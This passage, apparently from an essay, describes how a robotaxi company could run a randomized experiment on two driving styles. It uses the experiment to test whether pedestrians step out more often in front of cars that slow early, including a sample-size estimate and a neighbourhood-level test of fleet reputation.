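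A robotaxi company could measure that by randomly assigning its cars to one of two driving styles, both of which always brake for someone in the road. One style would slow down as soon as a pedestrian without priority approached the kerb, and the other would keep its speed until the pedestrian stepped out or clearly began to. The company would count every such encounter, including those in which the pedestrian waited. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% in the share of encounters in which the pedestrian steps out, it would need about 3,800 encounters with each style, and more if the same people appeared repeatedly.

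Because people can't tell which style a car has, they would respond to the fleet's reputation as well as to what the car in front of them did. The company should also use different styles in different neighbourhoods and track how often people step out in each over several months. If people step out more and more often only where the cars slow down early, reputation matters and there is a case for the firmer style. If that rate stays the same everywhere, a company can't justify firmer driving by claiming that people exploit cautious cars.
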